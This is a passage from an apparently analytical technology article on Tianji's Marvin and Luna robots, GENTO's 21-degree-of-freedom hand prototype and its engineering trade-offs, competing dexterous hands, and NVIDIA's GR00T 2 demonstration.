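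Luna also has close competitors. According to Gasgoo's *Product Launch*, the R1 Pro from the Chinese company Galaxea has 26 degrees of freedom, including two force-controlled arms with seven joints each. It carries up to 10 kilograms and can reach from the ground to 2 metres.

Skye, which GENTO did not list among its robots in Austin, has 23 degrees of freedom and a body that moves up and down instead of folding. The lift travels 910 millimetres, from 785 to 1,695. Tianji designed Skye to run around the clock, every day, for data collection and for reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. A vertical lift suits this use because a screw or a brake can hold the body in place, while a half-folded body needs steady torque in its joints. Running around the clock would still be hard on the arms' gears and torque sensors with either kind of body.

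### Marvin Pro and its computer

Marvin Pro has two M6 arms on a fixed base. It uses a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA robot computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for a fairly big policy, since a model with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 6 gigabytes. Speed is a tighter limit, because a single pass through that model takes at least 29 milliseconds at the Orin's memory speed of about 205 gigabytes per second.

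A policy of this size therefore cannot run inside the arm's fast control loops. *RynnWorld-Teleop* shows the usual solution on a robot with M6 arms. The policy runs 50 times a second, and a separate low-level program exchanges commands with the robot 500 times a second to keep the movement smooth. The delay in sending commands stayed between 18 and 30 milliseconds. A hand moving at 0.1 metres per second covers up to 3 millimetres in that time, so the arm's own controller has to handle any sudden contact.

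The Orin's successor, Jetson Thor, is a more powerful robot computer that NVIDIA began selling in 2025. GENTO does not say whether the voice-command demonstration in Austin ran entirely on the Orin or partly on a remote computer.

### Wheels or legs

Luna and Skye cannot climb stairs. Genesis AI accepts the same limitation in Eno, its headless wheeled robot. The company argues in The Next Web's *Genesis AI thinks the humanoid hype is wrong* that stairs rarely matter in logistics, factories, hospitals and hotels. It considers wheels cheaper to build, easier to stabilize and safer around people. Co-founder Zhou Xian says the hardest problem in robotics is manipulation, not locomotion. Tianji's product line fits that view, since the company makes arms but not legs.

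The main argument for legs is that people have built most of the world for walking. A robot with legs can climb stairs, step over a cable and stand where a wide base won't fit. Several makers are committing heavily to legged robots. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics plan to build 30,000 two-legged Atlas robots a year by 2028, and the Norwegian company 1X sold its first production run of 10,000 home robots within five days of opening preorders. Galaxea, which had concentrated on wheeled robots, has launched a two-legged one called Kengo. Gasgoo describes it dancing and interacting with people, but Galaxea had released no detailed specifications.

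Preorders and production plans show what companies and customers expect, not how well the robots work. The best evidence from actual work in The Next Web's reporting is for legs. Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 containers in a warehouse, though a wheeled robot could probably have done the same on the flat floor. The Next Web also reports that only 23 percent of humanoid buyers in China were satisfied. Those buyers may have been unhappy with the robots' hands, software or price, so Genesis AI is wrong to take the figure as support for its approach.

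Wheels seem the better choice today for a workbench or a hotel. Tianji intends Luna for homes, which are harder. Luna could serve a flat in a building with a lift, but in a two-floor house somebody would have to carry it upstairs or buy a second one.

### Deliveries and customers

GENTO's article contains several large numbers, and they count different things:

- **More than 10,000 M6 deliveries.** This is a running total and probably counts single arms. It would then be enough for about 5,000 two-armed robots.
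- **More than 2,000 force-controlled humanoid arms.** Tianji delivered these within four months of 2025, or about 500 a month.
- **More than 30,000 industrial robots.** This total covers Tianji's whole history, and most of them are probably conventional factory machines.
- **More than 400 customers.** GENTO also calls this total cumulative, so it may include laboratories that bought one arm years ago.
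- **At least 45 production or supply relationships.** These are with equipment makers and embodied-AI companies, and they are more likely to bring repeat orders.

Tianji already had more than 800 clients by the end of 2022, according to Caproasia, so the cumulative total of 400 customers must cover a narrower group, most likely buyers of force-controlled arms.

The first two figures are compatible if sales have sped up. If Tianji delivered only a few thousand M6 arms by the end of 2025, it must have delivered roughly 700 or 800 a month in 2026. 智东西 reported fast growth in orders and deliveries this year. The Next Web puts China's humanoid deliveries in 2025 at roughly 14,000 robots. Tianji's 2,000 arms would have equipped about 7 percent of them if every arm had gone into a two-armed robot in China.

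智东西 also reports that the Marvin range ranks first in the world in sales and that its customers include most of the leading embodied-AI companies. It names no source for the ranking. Neither GENTO nor 智东西 says how many Luna or Skye robots have been delivered.

### What buyers have published

GENTO names laboratories at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and the University of Chicago as customers but quotes none of them. At least seven research papers from July to October 2026 describe experiments on Tianji hardware, and they are better evidence that people outside the company use the arms.

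*PRISM* (2026) is the closest to factory work. The researchers fitted a Marvin two-armed robot with simple two-finger grippers and gave it tasks that included plugging a cable into a motor drive and tightening screws with a cordless screwdriver. In the cable task, the left arm picks up the cable behind the connector and passes it to the right arm, which lines up the connector and pushes it in. An operator teleoperated the robot with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers.

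Other groups bought the arms and fitted them with hands from other companies. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) and *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) both describe Tianji arms with 22-DoF hands from Sharpa. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) and *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) use 20-DoF hands from Wuji. These two papers describe the teleoperation system in almost the same words as *RynnWorld-Teleop*, so all three probably come from one customer.

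*Motus2* (August 2026) matters most for GENTO. Its researchers used a Marvin and two versions of Luna, one with Wuji hands and one with Sharpa hands, but did not use GENTO's own hands. Luna was therefore in use for research about three months before the booth in Austin, which supports Tianji's statement that deliveries had begun.

The papers are weaker evidence about force control. In *RynnWorld-Teleop*, the teleoperation software sends joint commands to the arms 200 times a second, well below the 1,000 GENTO advertises for the M6. The policies in *Agentic World Action Models* predict where each hand should go, not how hard it should push. An arm without torque sensors could accept the same kinds of command. These laboratories may have chosen Tianji for its force control, low weight, seven joints or price.

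Neither GENTO's article nor 智东西's report gives that price, and searching for it can turn up a different humanoid called Luna, which LimX Dynamics, another Chinese company, launched in May 2026. According to CnTechPost's *LimX Dynamics launches LimX Luna humanoid robot, targeting commercial interaction market* (2026), the LimX robot is 1.6 metres tall, has 27 degrees of freedom and costs 298,000 yuan, or about $43,800. It is meant for interacting with people in commercial spaces, so its price is a poor guide to what GENTO charges for a robot with two force-controlled arms.

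## The 21-degree-of-freedom hand

The research groups that put five-fingered hands on Tianji's arms bought the hands from two other companies, Sharpa and Wuji. The prototype GENTO took to Austin could eventually compete for those sales. According to GENTO's press release, it is an in-house design that the company had never shown in public.

In its Gizmodo article, GENTO says that rigid linkages move the fingers, outside forces can push the fingers back, and the hand uses "MIT force/position hybrid control", a form of impedance control. GENTO also calls the hand the last of five levels in a product range that starts with MEMS sensors. This could mean that the fingers contain Tianji's torque sensors, but GENTO doesn't say so in the article.

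GENTO has not published the hand's mass, fingertip force, lifetime, price or release date, or said whether it has touch sensors. The mass will matter on Tianji's light arm, whose 5-kilogram payload has to include the hand. For comparison, Sharpa's hand weighs 1.3 kilograms.

The number of motors is also unknown, and it can't be inferred from the 21 degrees of freedom. Xiaomi's new hand has 21 degrees of freedom and 26 motors, according to RFID世界网's *小米21自由度仿生灵巧手* (2026). Other hands have fewer motors than joints, because one motor can bend two joints together. If GENTO links the last two joints in each of the four fingers, as several makers do, its hand has 17 motors.

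### Rods, cables and motors in the fingers

Pressing with 15 newtons at the tip of an 80-millimetre finger takes a torque of 15 × 0.08 = 1.2 N·m at the finger's base joint. In a linkage-driven hand, a motor in the palm usually supplies this torque by pushing or pulling a stiff rod, which is pinned to the finger a few millimetres from the joint's axis. If that distance is 8 millimetres, the rod has to carry 1.2 / 0.008 = 150 newtons, ten times the force at the fingertip. Small actuators can supply that much force. The Hangzhou company Xynova makes electric cylinders 10 to 12 millimetres across that push with 100 to 360 newtons, according to 潮新闻's *一只土生土长的杭州灵巧手* (2026).

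A second rod can bend the next joint without another motor. It runs diagonally across the finger's first segment, from a pin on the palm to a pin on the second segment. Because the rod's length is fixed, it pulls the second segment round when the first one bends. *Open-TeleVision* (2024) describes an Inspire hand that uses linkages this way in every finger, so six motors move 12 joints. Each of the four fingers has one motor, and the thumb has two. However, each finger can follow only one fixed curve. It cannot bend at the knuckle and stay straight in the middle, as a person's finger does to hold a sheet of paper flat against the thumb.

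Linkages can also make two motors work together. When two rods attach side by side to one knuckle, pushing both bends the finger, and pushing one while pulling the other swings it sideways.

A tendon-driven hand replaces the rods with cables, which can run round corners, so the motors can sit in the forearm and the fingers can be thin and light. But a cable can only pull, so each joint needs a second cable or a spring to bring it back. This may be why Xiaomi's hand, which uses tendons for part of its drive, has more motors than joints. Cables also stretch more than rods. Under 150 newtons, a steel cable 1 millimetre thick and 200 millimetres long stretches by roughly 0.6 millimetres, which moves the fingertip about 6 millimetres if the cable acts 8 millimetres from the joint's axis. Under the same force, a steel rod 2 millimetres thick and 50 millimetres long changes length by about 0.01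 millimetres, which moves the fingertip about 0.1 millimetres.

Friction is the other problem with cables. A cable that slides round a curve loses tension according to

T_out = T_in · e^(−μφ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and φ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With a coefficient of 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn, 27 percent of the tension never reaches the finger. When the motor lets go, the friction acts the other way, so the finger keeps gripping harder than the motor's effort suggests.

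The third option is to put a motor at each joint, so every joint can move independently and there are no long rods or cables to stretch or wear. Hand makers call this direct drive. Elsewhere the term means a motor without gears, but a gearless motor thin enough for a finger could hardly produce 1.2 N·m, so most of these hands probably contain gears. The motors make the fingers thicker and heavier, and their heat builds up close to the object. Linker Robotics has kept such a hand to 740 grams, with a drive unit for each of its 20 joints, according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026).

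Xynova sells two kinds of hand. The Prima 1 has a motor at each joint and weighs 850 grams. The Flex 2 combines tendons with joint motors, and Xynova says its palm weighs about 400 grams. That figure may leave out motors further back, since a major reason to use tendons is to move weight out of the hand. Xynova recommends the Prima 1 for research and collecting training data, and the Flex 2 for large-scale commercial use.

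中财网 reported in July that the industry had not settled on one design. 向 (2026), in *WRC 上，我们看到的关于灵巧手的真相*, a report from a Beijing robot show in August, found that hybrid drives were the new favourite but robots in actual use relied on hands with few degrees of freedom. Linkages are common in those simpler hands. A new company, 中科慧思, sells a linkage hand with six motors and 11 joints for a few thousand yuan, according to 智东西's *一场发布会亮相4款灵巧手，中科慧思让机器人拥有真正“干活”的手* (2026). Its more capable linkage hand has 20 joints and 16 motors and weighs up to 900 grams. *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes a linkage-driven research hand with 16 degrees of freedom. GENTO's 21 degrees of freedom would be a lot for a linkage hand, because it is hard to fit so many rods and pins into a palm.

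### Half a degree of backlash

GENTO says its hand addresses four problems at once, and backlash is one of them. If the joint at the base of an 80-millimetre finger has 0.5 degrees of free play, the fingertip can move by

80 × 0.5 × π/180 ≈ 0.7 mm

before the motor has any effect on it. That is as far as a 4-millimetre machine screw sinks in a full turn. It hardly matters when the hand holds a bottle, because the grip presses all the parts to one side of their play. It matters when fingers change direction, for example when they roll a small nut onto a thread. The motor then has to cross the gap before it can push the other way, and during that time the hand cannot control the force.

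A linkage has some play even without gear teeth, because each pin needs a little clearance to turn. The fingertip moves by more than this clearance because it is farther from the joint's axis than the pin is. A clearance of 0.02 millimetres at a pin 8 millimetres from the axis lets the tip of an 80-millimetre finger move by 0.2 millimetres. A rod has a pin at each end, so the total is 0.4 millimetres. The next joint's rod adds more play, as do any gears between the motor and the first pin.

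GENTO's remedy for backlash is "high-precision, low-clearance" linkages, which are sensible but expensive because tight pins need accurate holes. Tight pins can also add friction if the parts are slightly out of line, and they wear, so play may increase with use. GENTO gives no backlash angle for the prototype, new or worn.

Repeatability figures are a poor substitute for backlash measurements. Xynova claims 0.2 millimetres or better for Flex 2, and Galaxea's *Dexterous Hand* lists the same figure for Inspire's RH56DFX, the model that the University of Colorado later tested. A repeatability test often approaches the same point from the same direction each time, so the parts rest against the same side of the gap between them and the test can miss the backlash completely.

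### An overload path around the gears

Fingers are the most exposed part of a robot, and the arm behind them is far stronger. If an arm with a programmed stiffness of 15,000 N/m is given a target 5 millimetres too low and comes down on a table with one bent finger underneath, it pushes with up to 75 newtons. At the end of an 80-millimetre finger, that force puts 6 N·m on the base joint, five times the torque needed for a firm 15-newton press. If the finger cannot yield, the load passes through the rod into the small gears behind it and can break their teeth.

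An overload path protects the gears by letting the finger give way under excess load. One version is a slip clutch between the gears and the rod. If the clutch slips at 2 N·m, the finger folds once the force at its tip reaches 25 newtons, and the gears never carry more than 2 N·m from the push. A pre-compressed spring works similarly. It stays rigid up to a chosen load, gives way above it and then returns the finger to its place. A clutch doesn't return the finger, so the hand needs an angle sensor on the finger's side of the clutch to measure the finger's new position.

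A hard stop protects against forces in the other direction. If something pushes a straight finger backwards, the finger presses against a solid part of the palm, and the load goes into the frame instead of the rod. GENTO describes its transmission as resistant to impact and overload but does not say whether it uses clutches, springs, stops or just stronger parts.

Fingers that move when pushed also have some protection, because their gears turn instead of holding firm. This works well against a slow push, but in a sudden knock the gears have to spin the motor up almost instantly, and the motor's inertia strains the gear teeth.

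Published lifetimes are of little use in judging any of this. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) compares the specifications of three hands and notes that the lifetimes of the hands themselves are for unloaded motion. Sharpa rates its Wave hand for more than a million empty cycles, and Wuji rated its first hand for at least 300,000 empty grips. A hand that grips something every ten seconds for eight hours a day makes 2,880 grips a day. At that rate, 300,000 grips would last 104 days and a million would last 347, if gripping real objects causes no extra wear. The soft skin on Sharpa's fingertips is rated under load for 100,000 cycles at 40 newtons, which would last 35 days at the same rate.

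### Backdrivability against gripping force

GENTO's other two aims are fingers that an outside force can move and a high fingertip force. They conflict because of the gears. For a motor with torque τ_m and rotor inertia J, a total gear ratio N, an efficiency η and a finger of length L,

F = ηNτ_m / L

m = N²J / L²

F is the force at the fingertip, and m is the motor rotor's apparent mass when someone pushes the fingertip. F grows with the gear ratio N, but m grows with N², as in the arm's joints. The rotor has to spin N times faster than the finger, so accelerating it takes N times the torque, and the gears multiply that torque by N again at the finger.

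For example, a motor with a torque of 0.005 N·m, a rotor inertia of 0.00000002 kg·m² and a gear ratio of 200 at 80 percent efficiency produces 10 newtons at the end of an 80-millimetre finger, where the rotor feels like a mass of 125 grams. Doubling the ratio to 400 doubles the force to 20 newtons, but it quadruples the felt mass to 500 grams and halves the finger's speed. When the finger hits something hard, the peak force grows with the square root of the felt mass, so it would double at the same impact speed.

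The designer could instead double the motor current, which does not change the felt mass but produces four times as much heat in the coils. A hand can do this briefly. *Physical AI* points out that maximum fingertip force ratings do not state how long a hand can sustain that force, and that the relevant figure for squeezing a stiff trigger is the sustained force.

A linkage can ease the conflict in a few ways. The simplest is to waste less force in friction. With 60 percent efficiency, the example motor would produce 7.5 newtons, and with 90 percent it would produce 11.3, with no change in the felt mass. Efficiency helps even more when something pushes the finger back. For many gears and screws, the efficiency in reverse is roughly

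η_back ≈ 2 − 1/η

which gives 33 percent for a 60 percent drive and 89 percent for a 90 percent one. At 50 percent or less the drive locks, and no push on the finger will turn it. GENTO attributes the hand's higher force to "an efficient linkage mechanism", and this is the best argument that one design could improve both force and backdrivability. But pins usually waste much less than gears or screws do, so good rods cannot rescue an inefficient gearbox.

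Using two motors on one knuckle also increases the force. When both push together, the force doubles to 20 newtons while the felt mass only doubles, to 250 grams. In a hand with a separate motor for each motion, the motor that swings the finger sideways adds nothing to the grip.

A linkage's ratio also changes as the finger bends, because the rod's line of force moves closer to the joint's axis or further from it. The designer can choose a low ratio for the open hand, so that the fingers close quickly, and a high ratio for the angles at which they usually grip. The higher ratio still increases the felt mass more than the force. If the ratio rises from 200 to 250 during a grip, the force rises by 25 percent and the felt mass by 56 percent.

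GENTO's only evidence that the prototype achieves all this is a description. The article mentions "greater rated fingertip force within the same finger dimensions" but gives neither the force nor the hand used for comparison. Inspire has published a backdrivable torque of 0.05 N·m for its new hand, the RH5MK1, according to Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026). If that is the torque needed to start a finger's base joint moving, a push of about 0.6 newtons, roughly the weight of a large egg, is enough at the tip of an 80-millimetre finger. This applies only to slow pushes, because a fast one also has to overcome the felt mass, which Inspire's announcement doesn't give.

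### "MIT" control and a paper cup

"MIT" control takes its name from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose small four-legged robot Mini Cheetah made the method popular. *Physical AI* lists it as an impedance mode of Sharpa's hand. Each joint receives five numbers and calculates its torque from them:

τ = K_p(q_d − q) + K_d(q̇_d − q̇) + τ_ff

The joint's angle is q and its target is q_d, and q̇ and q̇_d are the corresponding speeds. K_p is a stiffness and K_d a damping, as in the impedance control of an arm but for a single joint. The joint applies the extra torque τ_ff whatever its position. With a high K_p and τ_ff at zero, the finger moves to an angle and holds it firmly, while with K_p and K_d at zero it only applies a torque. Most grasps need settings between these two.

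Suppose a finger and thumb pick up a paper cup. The finger touches the cup at an angle of 0.8 radians, and its target is 1.0, inside the cup. With a stiffness of 0.4 N·m per radian and no extra torque, the finger stops against the side and pushes with

τ = 0.4 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.08 N·m

or 1 newton at the end of an 80-millimetre finger. The damping term is zero, because the finger and its target are both still. The thumb pushes back with the same force. If the coefficient of friction between cup and fingers is 0.5, the two contacts can hold up 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 newton, or about 100 grams.

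Someone then pours in water until the cup weighs 160 grams, which needs about 1.6 newtons of grip. The controller sets τ_ff to 0.08 N·m, and the total torque rises to 0.16 N·m, which gives 2 newtons at the fingertip. The cup's side bends inward by 4 millimetres, so the finger turns by another 0.05 radians and the spring part drops from 0.08 to 0.06 N·m. The grip settles at 1.75 newtons, which is still enough.

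The low stiffness also helps the grip tolerate errors in the cup's estimated width. If the cup is 4 millimetres wider than estimated from the camera image, the force rises by only 0.25 newtons. With a stiffness of 20 N·m per radian, the same error would add 12.5 newtons and crush the cup. If the cup slips out, the finger stops closing at 1.2 radians, where the spring balances the extra torque. A finger under pure torque control would keep closing until it hit something.

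All this assumes that the finger delivers the torque calculated by the formula. If transmission friction is 0.05 N·m, the figure Inspire gives for its hand, it can absorb more than half of the first 0.08 N·m. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) measured this kind of error in a simple gripper. With a calibration made while the force was rising, a command for 5 newtons produced 4.06 when the force was falling. A second calibration for falling forces brought the average error to within 7 percent at every setting.

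A linkage requires a further correction because its ratio changes with the angle. The same motor torque produces a different grip force on a wide cup than on a narrow one unless the software accounts for the rod's geometry. Torque sensors in the finger joints would detect both errors. Sharpa puts five in its hand, at the base of the thumb and each finger, and Tianji has the expertise to do the same.

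Hands that accept only position commands can imitate part of this behaviour. Wuji's first hand is one of them. Its joints are self-locking, so it yields only when software moves the target position. *Transferring Contact, Not Just Motion* (2026) describes a controller that works through position commands. It follows the requested pose while the load is light and backs off only the joints whose torque is above a limit. It can reduce force but never add it, which prevents it from pushing a finger deeper into an object.

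### GENTO's competitors in 2026

The table compares GENTO's prototype with five current hands. A joint counts as driven if the maker says it moves independently under its own power. The Wuji Hand 2 entry comes from NVIDIA's specifications, as reported in EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026). The ROBOTERA entry comes from Gasgoo's *ROBOTERA Launches High-DoF Dexterous Hand, Integrates With NVIDIA GR00T 2 Ecosystem* (2026). The Sharpa entry combines *Physical AI* with a Sharpa press release (2026), and the DexHand021 Pro entry comes from a DexRobot press release (2025).

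| Hand | Joints | Driven joints | Transmission | Touch sensing | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENTO prototype | 21 | not given | linkages | not given | none |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | 22 | not given | over 1,000 pixels per fingertip, 0.02 N | 1.3 kg, 20 N at the fingertip |
| Wuji Hand 2 | 20 | not given | not given | yes, no details | force control at 1 kHz |
| Inspire RH5MK1 | 22 | 22 | motors at the joints | fingers and palm, 0.005 N at the fingertips | opens and closes 5 times a second |
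| ROBOTERA XHAND 1 Pro-U | not given | not given | linkages in four fingertips | fingertips and palm | 40 units for sale |
| DexHand021 Pro | 22 | 18 | paired tendons | over 400 sensing units | over 300,000 test cycles |

Advertised degree-of-freedom totals often don't distinguish joints from motors. DexRobot's release lists 22 joints for DexHand021 Pro, 18 of them active. In August 2026, 财经网's *灵巧智能WRC 2026* (2026) described the same hand, still the company's flagship, as having 22 degrees of freedom and didn't mention that 18 are active. DexRobot also builds the wrist and hand as one unit, so some of the 22 may be wrist joints, which would otherwise be part of the arm.

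Independently driven joints are an advantage only if the person or policy controlling them has a use for them, and ROBOTERA has deliberately gone back to fewer motors. Its earlier XHAND 1 Pro had 21 joints, all driven. For the Pro-U, released a week after CoRL, the company mechanically linked the four fingertips, removed a thumb joint and added a palm joint. If nothing else changed, the new hand has 21 joints and 17 motors. ROBOTERA made the changes to match a wearable device that records people's hand movements for NVIDIA's software, and it says the linked fingertips make the relation between the joints clearer.

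The most obvious gap in what GENTO has published is touch sensing, which the other five hands all have. A joint torque sensor can detect that something is pushing a finger, but not where it is pushing or whether the object has begun to slip. Sharpa's touch sensors use a small camera behind a soft fingertip to calculate force from how the surface deforms. In standard mode they report only 30 times a second, with a delay of about 50 milliseconds, while the joints take new commands 500 times a second. A fingertip closing at 0.1 metres per second travels 5 millimetres during that delay. The faster mode cuts the delay to about 20 milliseconds but needs a separate computer to process the images.

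*Physical AI* warns that makers' ratings are not directly comparable, because test conditions differ or are not given. Prices are a little easier to compare. Unitree's Dex5-S, which has 22 joints with a motor at each, starts at 39,900 yuan, or about $5,900, according to 钛媒体's *灵巧手不是等AGI才用* (2026). GENTO will therefore have to compete with a hand that has at least as many joints, at a price many laboratories can afford.

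### What the University of Colorado found in an Inspire hand

Galaxea lists a force resolution of 0.5 newtons for Inspire's RH56DFX, the hand with six motors and 12 joints. It also lists a "force-position hybrid control algorithm", much the same phrase that GENTO uses for its prototype. In tests at the University of Colorado Boulder, Tan, Xie and Correll (2026) found that at high speed the hand's force could overshoot its limit by as much as 1,618 percent, a peak of about 17 times the limit (*Characterization, Analytical Planning, and Hybrid Force Control for the Inspire RH56DFX Hand*).

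The overshoot came mostly from delay. The first sensor reading came back 66 milliseconds after a command. The fingers also moved at a constant speed, without slowing near their target. A fingertip moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 13 millimetres in 66 milliseconds, so it could squeeze an object hard before a stop command took effect. The researchers measured the overshoot by driving a finger into a rigid 4-centimetre cube at seven speeds and five force limits, with 20 trials for each combination. It rose sharply with speed and was small at the slowest setting.

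The hand also reports force as a unitless number from 0 to 1,000. To convert the numbers to newtons, Tan and colleagues pressed the index finger, middle finger and thumb against a force gauge. The readings were very consistent, but each digit had its own scale. A reading of 1,000 means about 7.1 newtons for the index finger, 6.5 for the middle finger and 12.9 for the thumb. A program that sends the same number to the thumb and either finger therefore commands nearly twice as much force from the thumb.

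A software change removed much of the overshoot. The researchers had the fingers close at full speed, then switch to the slowest speed just before the expected contact. This kept the overshoot close to that of a finger moving slowly all the way, but avoided most of the delay. The method works only if the robot knows roughly where the object's surface is.

With the calibrated readings, the hand could detect a peg entering a hole. The robot slid the peg across a board and let go after the thumb's force reading spiked and fell. It succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but in only 2 when it relied on a force sensor in the wrist instead. The researchers set each threshold at ten times the sensor's noise, which was about 1.1 newtons for the wrist and 0.12 for the fingers. The wrist reading therefore had to reach 11 newtons before the robot reacted, compared with 1.2 for the thumb. A quieter wrist sensor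 or a lower threshold might have done better.

In the largest test, the robot tried 150 grasps with each of three methods on 15 objects, including an egg, a raspberry and a paper cup. It was given each object's exact position and width. Closing the hand like a simple gripper worked 48 percent of the time, while placing the thumb against the object before closing the fingers worked 87 percent of the time. For the five delicate objects, closing the hand in small steps worked best, at 94 percent. The thumb-first method was faster but worked on 80 percent of those grasps, and it sometimes damaged an object or sent it skidding away.

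## NVIDIA's GR00T 2 demonstration on Marvin Pro

NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 at CoRL on 9 November 2026. In one of its demonstrations, a custom Marvin Pro with two dexterous hands prepared banana yogurt. The model has to determine from camera images where objects are and how to move, whereas in the Colorado tests researchers wrote the grasping routines and gave the robot each object's position.

GR00T 2 is a world action model, which predicts future video and robot actions together. According to Docca, NVIDIA built it on Cosmos, its family of video-generating models. The fullest press account of NVIDIA's tests is in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅 (Huxiu).

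### Predicting video and actions together

A world action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plug in the socket", usually along with the robot's joint angles. It predicts a short video and the movements that go with it.

The previous model, GR00T N1.7, predicts only actions. According to *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026), one network interprets the images and the instruction, then passes its internal results to a second network, a diffusion transformer, which produces the actions. According to 虎嗅, GR00T 2 uses a single diffusion transformer to produce both the video and the actions.

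A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic result. In a common version of the method, training starts with a real recording x, which contains the video and the actions that followed a given moment. The computer mixes it with noise ε:

x_s = (1 − s)ε + s·x

At s = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at s = 1 it is the original recording. The model receives the mixture, the value of s and the inputs c, and predicts the direction v that leads from the noise to the recording. Training reduces the error

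L = ‖v(x_s, s, c) − (x − ε)‖²

Suppose one number in the recording is a hand movement of 12 millimetres, and the noise for that number is −8. Halfway between them, the mixture is 2. The correct direction is 12 − (−8) = 20, and following it for the remaining half gives 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12. When the trained model controls a robot, it has no recording, so it starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted direction in several steps.

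The transformer divides the video and the actions into small pieces, and at each step it can use every piece to update the others. In an early step, the actions might move the hand left while the plug in the video drifts right. Real recordings almost never contain that combination, so later steps make the two consistent.

A prediction can look right and still be wrong about force. In the earlier insertion example, a misplaced pin pressed on the side of its hole with 30 newtons at high stiffness and 1 newton at low stiffness, but the two cases would look almost the same on camera.

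### Learning from people's hands

A video of a person contains no robot commands, so a model that predicts only actions cannot use it until someone estimates what the hands did. A world action model can learn from the video directly. In its simplest form, the training error has two parts,

L = L_video + m·L_action

where m is 1 for recordings that include actions and 0 for those that don't. A video of someone peeling a banana still trains the model to predict how the skin bends and tears. The same transformer later predicts the robot's actions, so it can use what it learned.

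Developers can also estimate actions from video. *PointWAM* (2026) trained the older GR00T N1.6 on human recordings by treating each hand's next position as its action. It described each hand with 22 numbers per frame: three for the wrist's position, four for its orientation and 15 for the positions of the five fingertips. These numbers record where the hand goes but not how hard it presses.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page for Cosmos, lists 57 numbers for first-person human motion and 10 for a single robot arm. Ten numbers would cover a gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. GR00T 2 may use the same formats, since it is based on Cosmos.

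The table shows GR00T 2's pretraining data, using the hours that 虎嗅 reports.

| Source | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| First-person human video | about 403,000 | 92.3% |
| Demonstrations with hand-held grippers | 10,000 | 2.3% |
| Robot teleoperation | 23,500 | 5.4% |

For the gripper recordings, a person does the task with a handheld, robot-style gripper, without a robot. These recordings are closer to robot data than ordinary video is, because the tool opens and closes like a robot's gripper. Teleoperation data is the closest match but the slowest to collect. Ten robots running eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would produce 20,000 hours a year and take about two decades to match the amount of human video. The shares in the table may differ from each source's influence on the model, since developers can repeat scarce data more often during training.

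NVIDIA's earlier research gave it a reason to collect so much video. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes EgoScale, a study whose data later went into GR00T N1.7. When the researchers increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71. NVIDIA called this the first scaling law for robot dexterity. Human video alone was not enough, and the training also included about 50 hours of people wearing gloves, wrist trackers and cameras arranged like the robot's, and about 4 hours of robot data.

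In EgoScale, each tenfold increase in video added about 0.32 to the score. GR00T 2 has 403,000 hours of human video, about 19 times as much as EgoScale. At that amount, the same trend would give a score of about 1.1, above the maximum of 1, so the gains on those tasks must level off before then.

NVIDIA tested the effect again for GR00T 2, this time on 72 tasks with real robots. In a controlled comparison, average progress rose from 50 to 70 percent as the amount of human video increased, which is good evidence that the video helps. But progress scores normally give credit for unfinished work, so average progress of 70 percent does not mean that 70 percent of attempts succeeded. A robot that completes four of five steps might score 80 percent and still fail the task.

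### The exoskeleton and the banana yogurt

GENTO briefly describes the demonstration on the custom Marvin Pro in its Gizmodo article. Researchers recorded a person's hand movements with an exoskeleton, a set of jointed links worn on the hand, and transferred the skills to the robot for tasks such as preparing banana yogurt.

The device is probably DexUMI, though GENTO does not name it. Researchers from Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions presented DexUMI in 2025. They included Jim Fan, who leads NVIDIA's robotics research and introduced GR00T 2 at CoRL.

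DexUMI addresses the mismatch between human and robot fingers. If a person's finger is 80 millimetres long and a robot's is 100, bending both by 30 degrees at the base moves the tips sideways by 40 and 50 millimetres, a difference large enough to miss a spoon handle. DexUMI therefore designs each exoskeleton around a particular robot hand, so that the wearer's fingertips follow paths the robot's fingertips can also follow. Sensors in the exoskeleton's joints measure the angles, and software converts them into commands for the robot's joints. A separate tracker records the wrist's position.

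The wearer touches the objects directly and can feel a banana starting to give way, which a person teleoperating a robot often has to judge by eye.

The camera images need converting too, because they show a human hand inside an exoskeleton. DexUMI's software removes the hand and the device from the video and inserts the robot hand in the same pose. The policy is then trained on images that roughly match those from the robot's camera. In the original study, this method averaged an 86 percent success rate across tasks with two robot hands, one from Inspire and one from ROBOTERA. GR00T 2 may need less editing, since it has already been trained on large amounts of unedited human video.

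The robot's arms then have to move the hands in a similar way. GR00T N1.7 predicts how far a hand should move from its current position, not where it should be in the room. If GR00T 2 does the same, a recording made at a kitchen counter can still be useful for a robot at a bench of a different height. Marvin Pro's base is fixed, so all the ingredients have to be within its reach.

GENTO says only that the robot had "two dexterous hands". In the same article, it identifies Luna's hands as its own and would have had every reason to do so here, so the hands on NVIDIA's robot probably came from another company. ROBOTERA is a likely candidate, because DexUMI had already worked with one of its hands and, a week after CoRL, ROBOTERA released another that matches a wearable recorder for NVIDIA's software. Sharpa is also possible, because the survey's account of N1.7 mentions a reference humanoid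 with two Sharpa Wave hands.

GENTO credits Tianji with the robot platform and its custom head and body, but not with any part of the model. Docca's list of companies working with NVIDIA on its CoRL technologies does not include Tianji, though the list gives only examples. Tianji most likely contributed only the hardware. The claim in GENTO's subheading that Marvin Pro "powers" the GR00T 2 demonstrations is overstated, because NVIDIA also used other robots.

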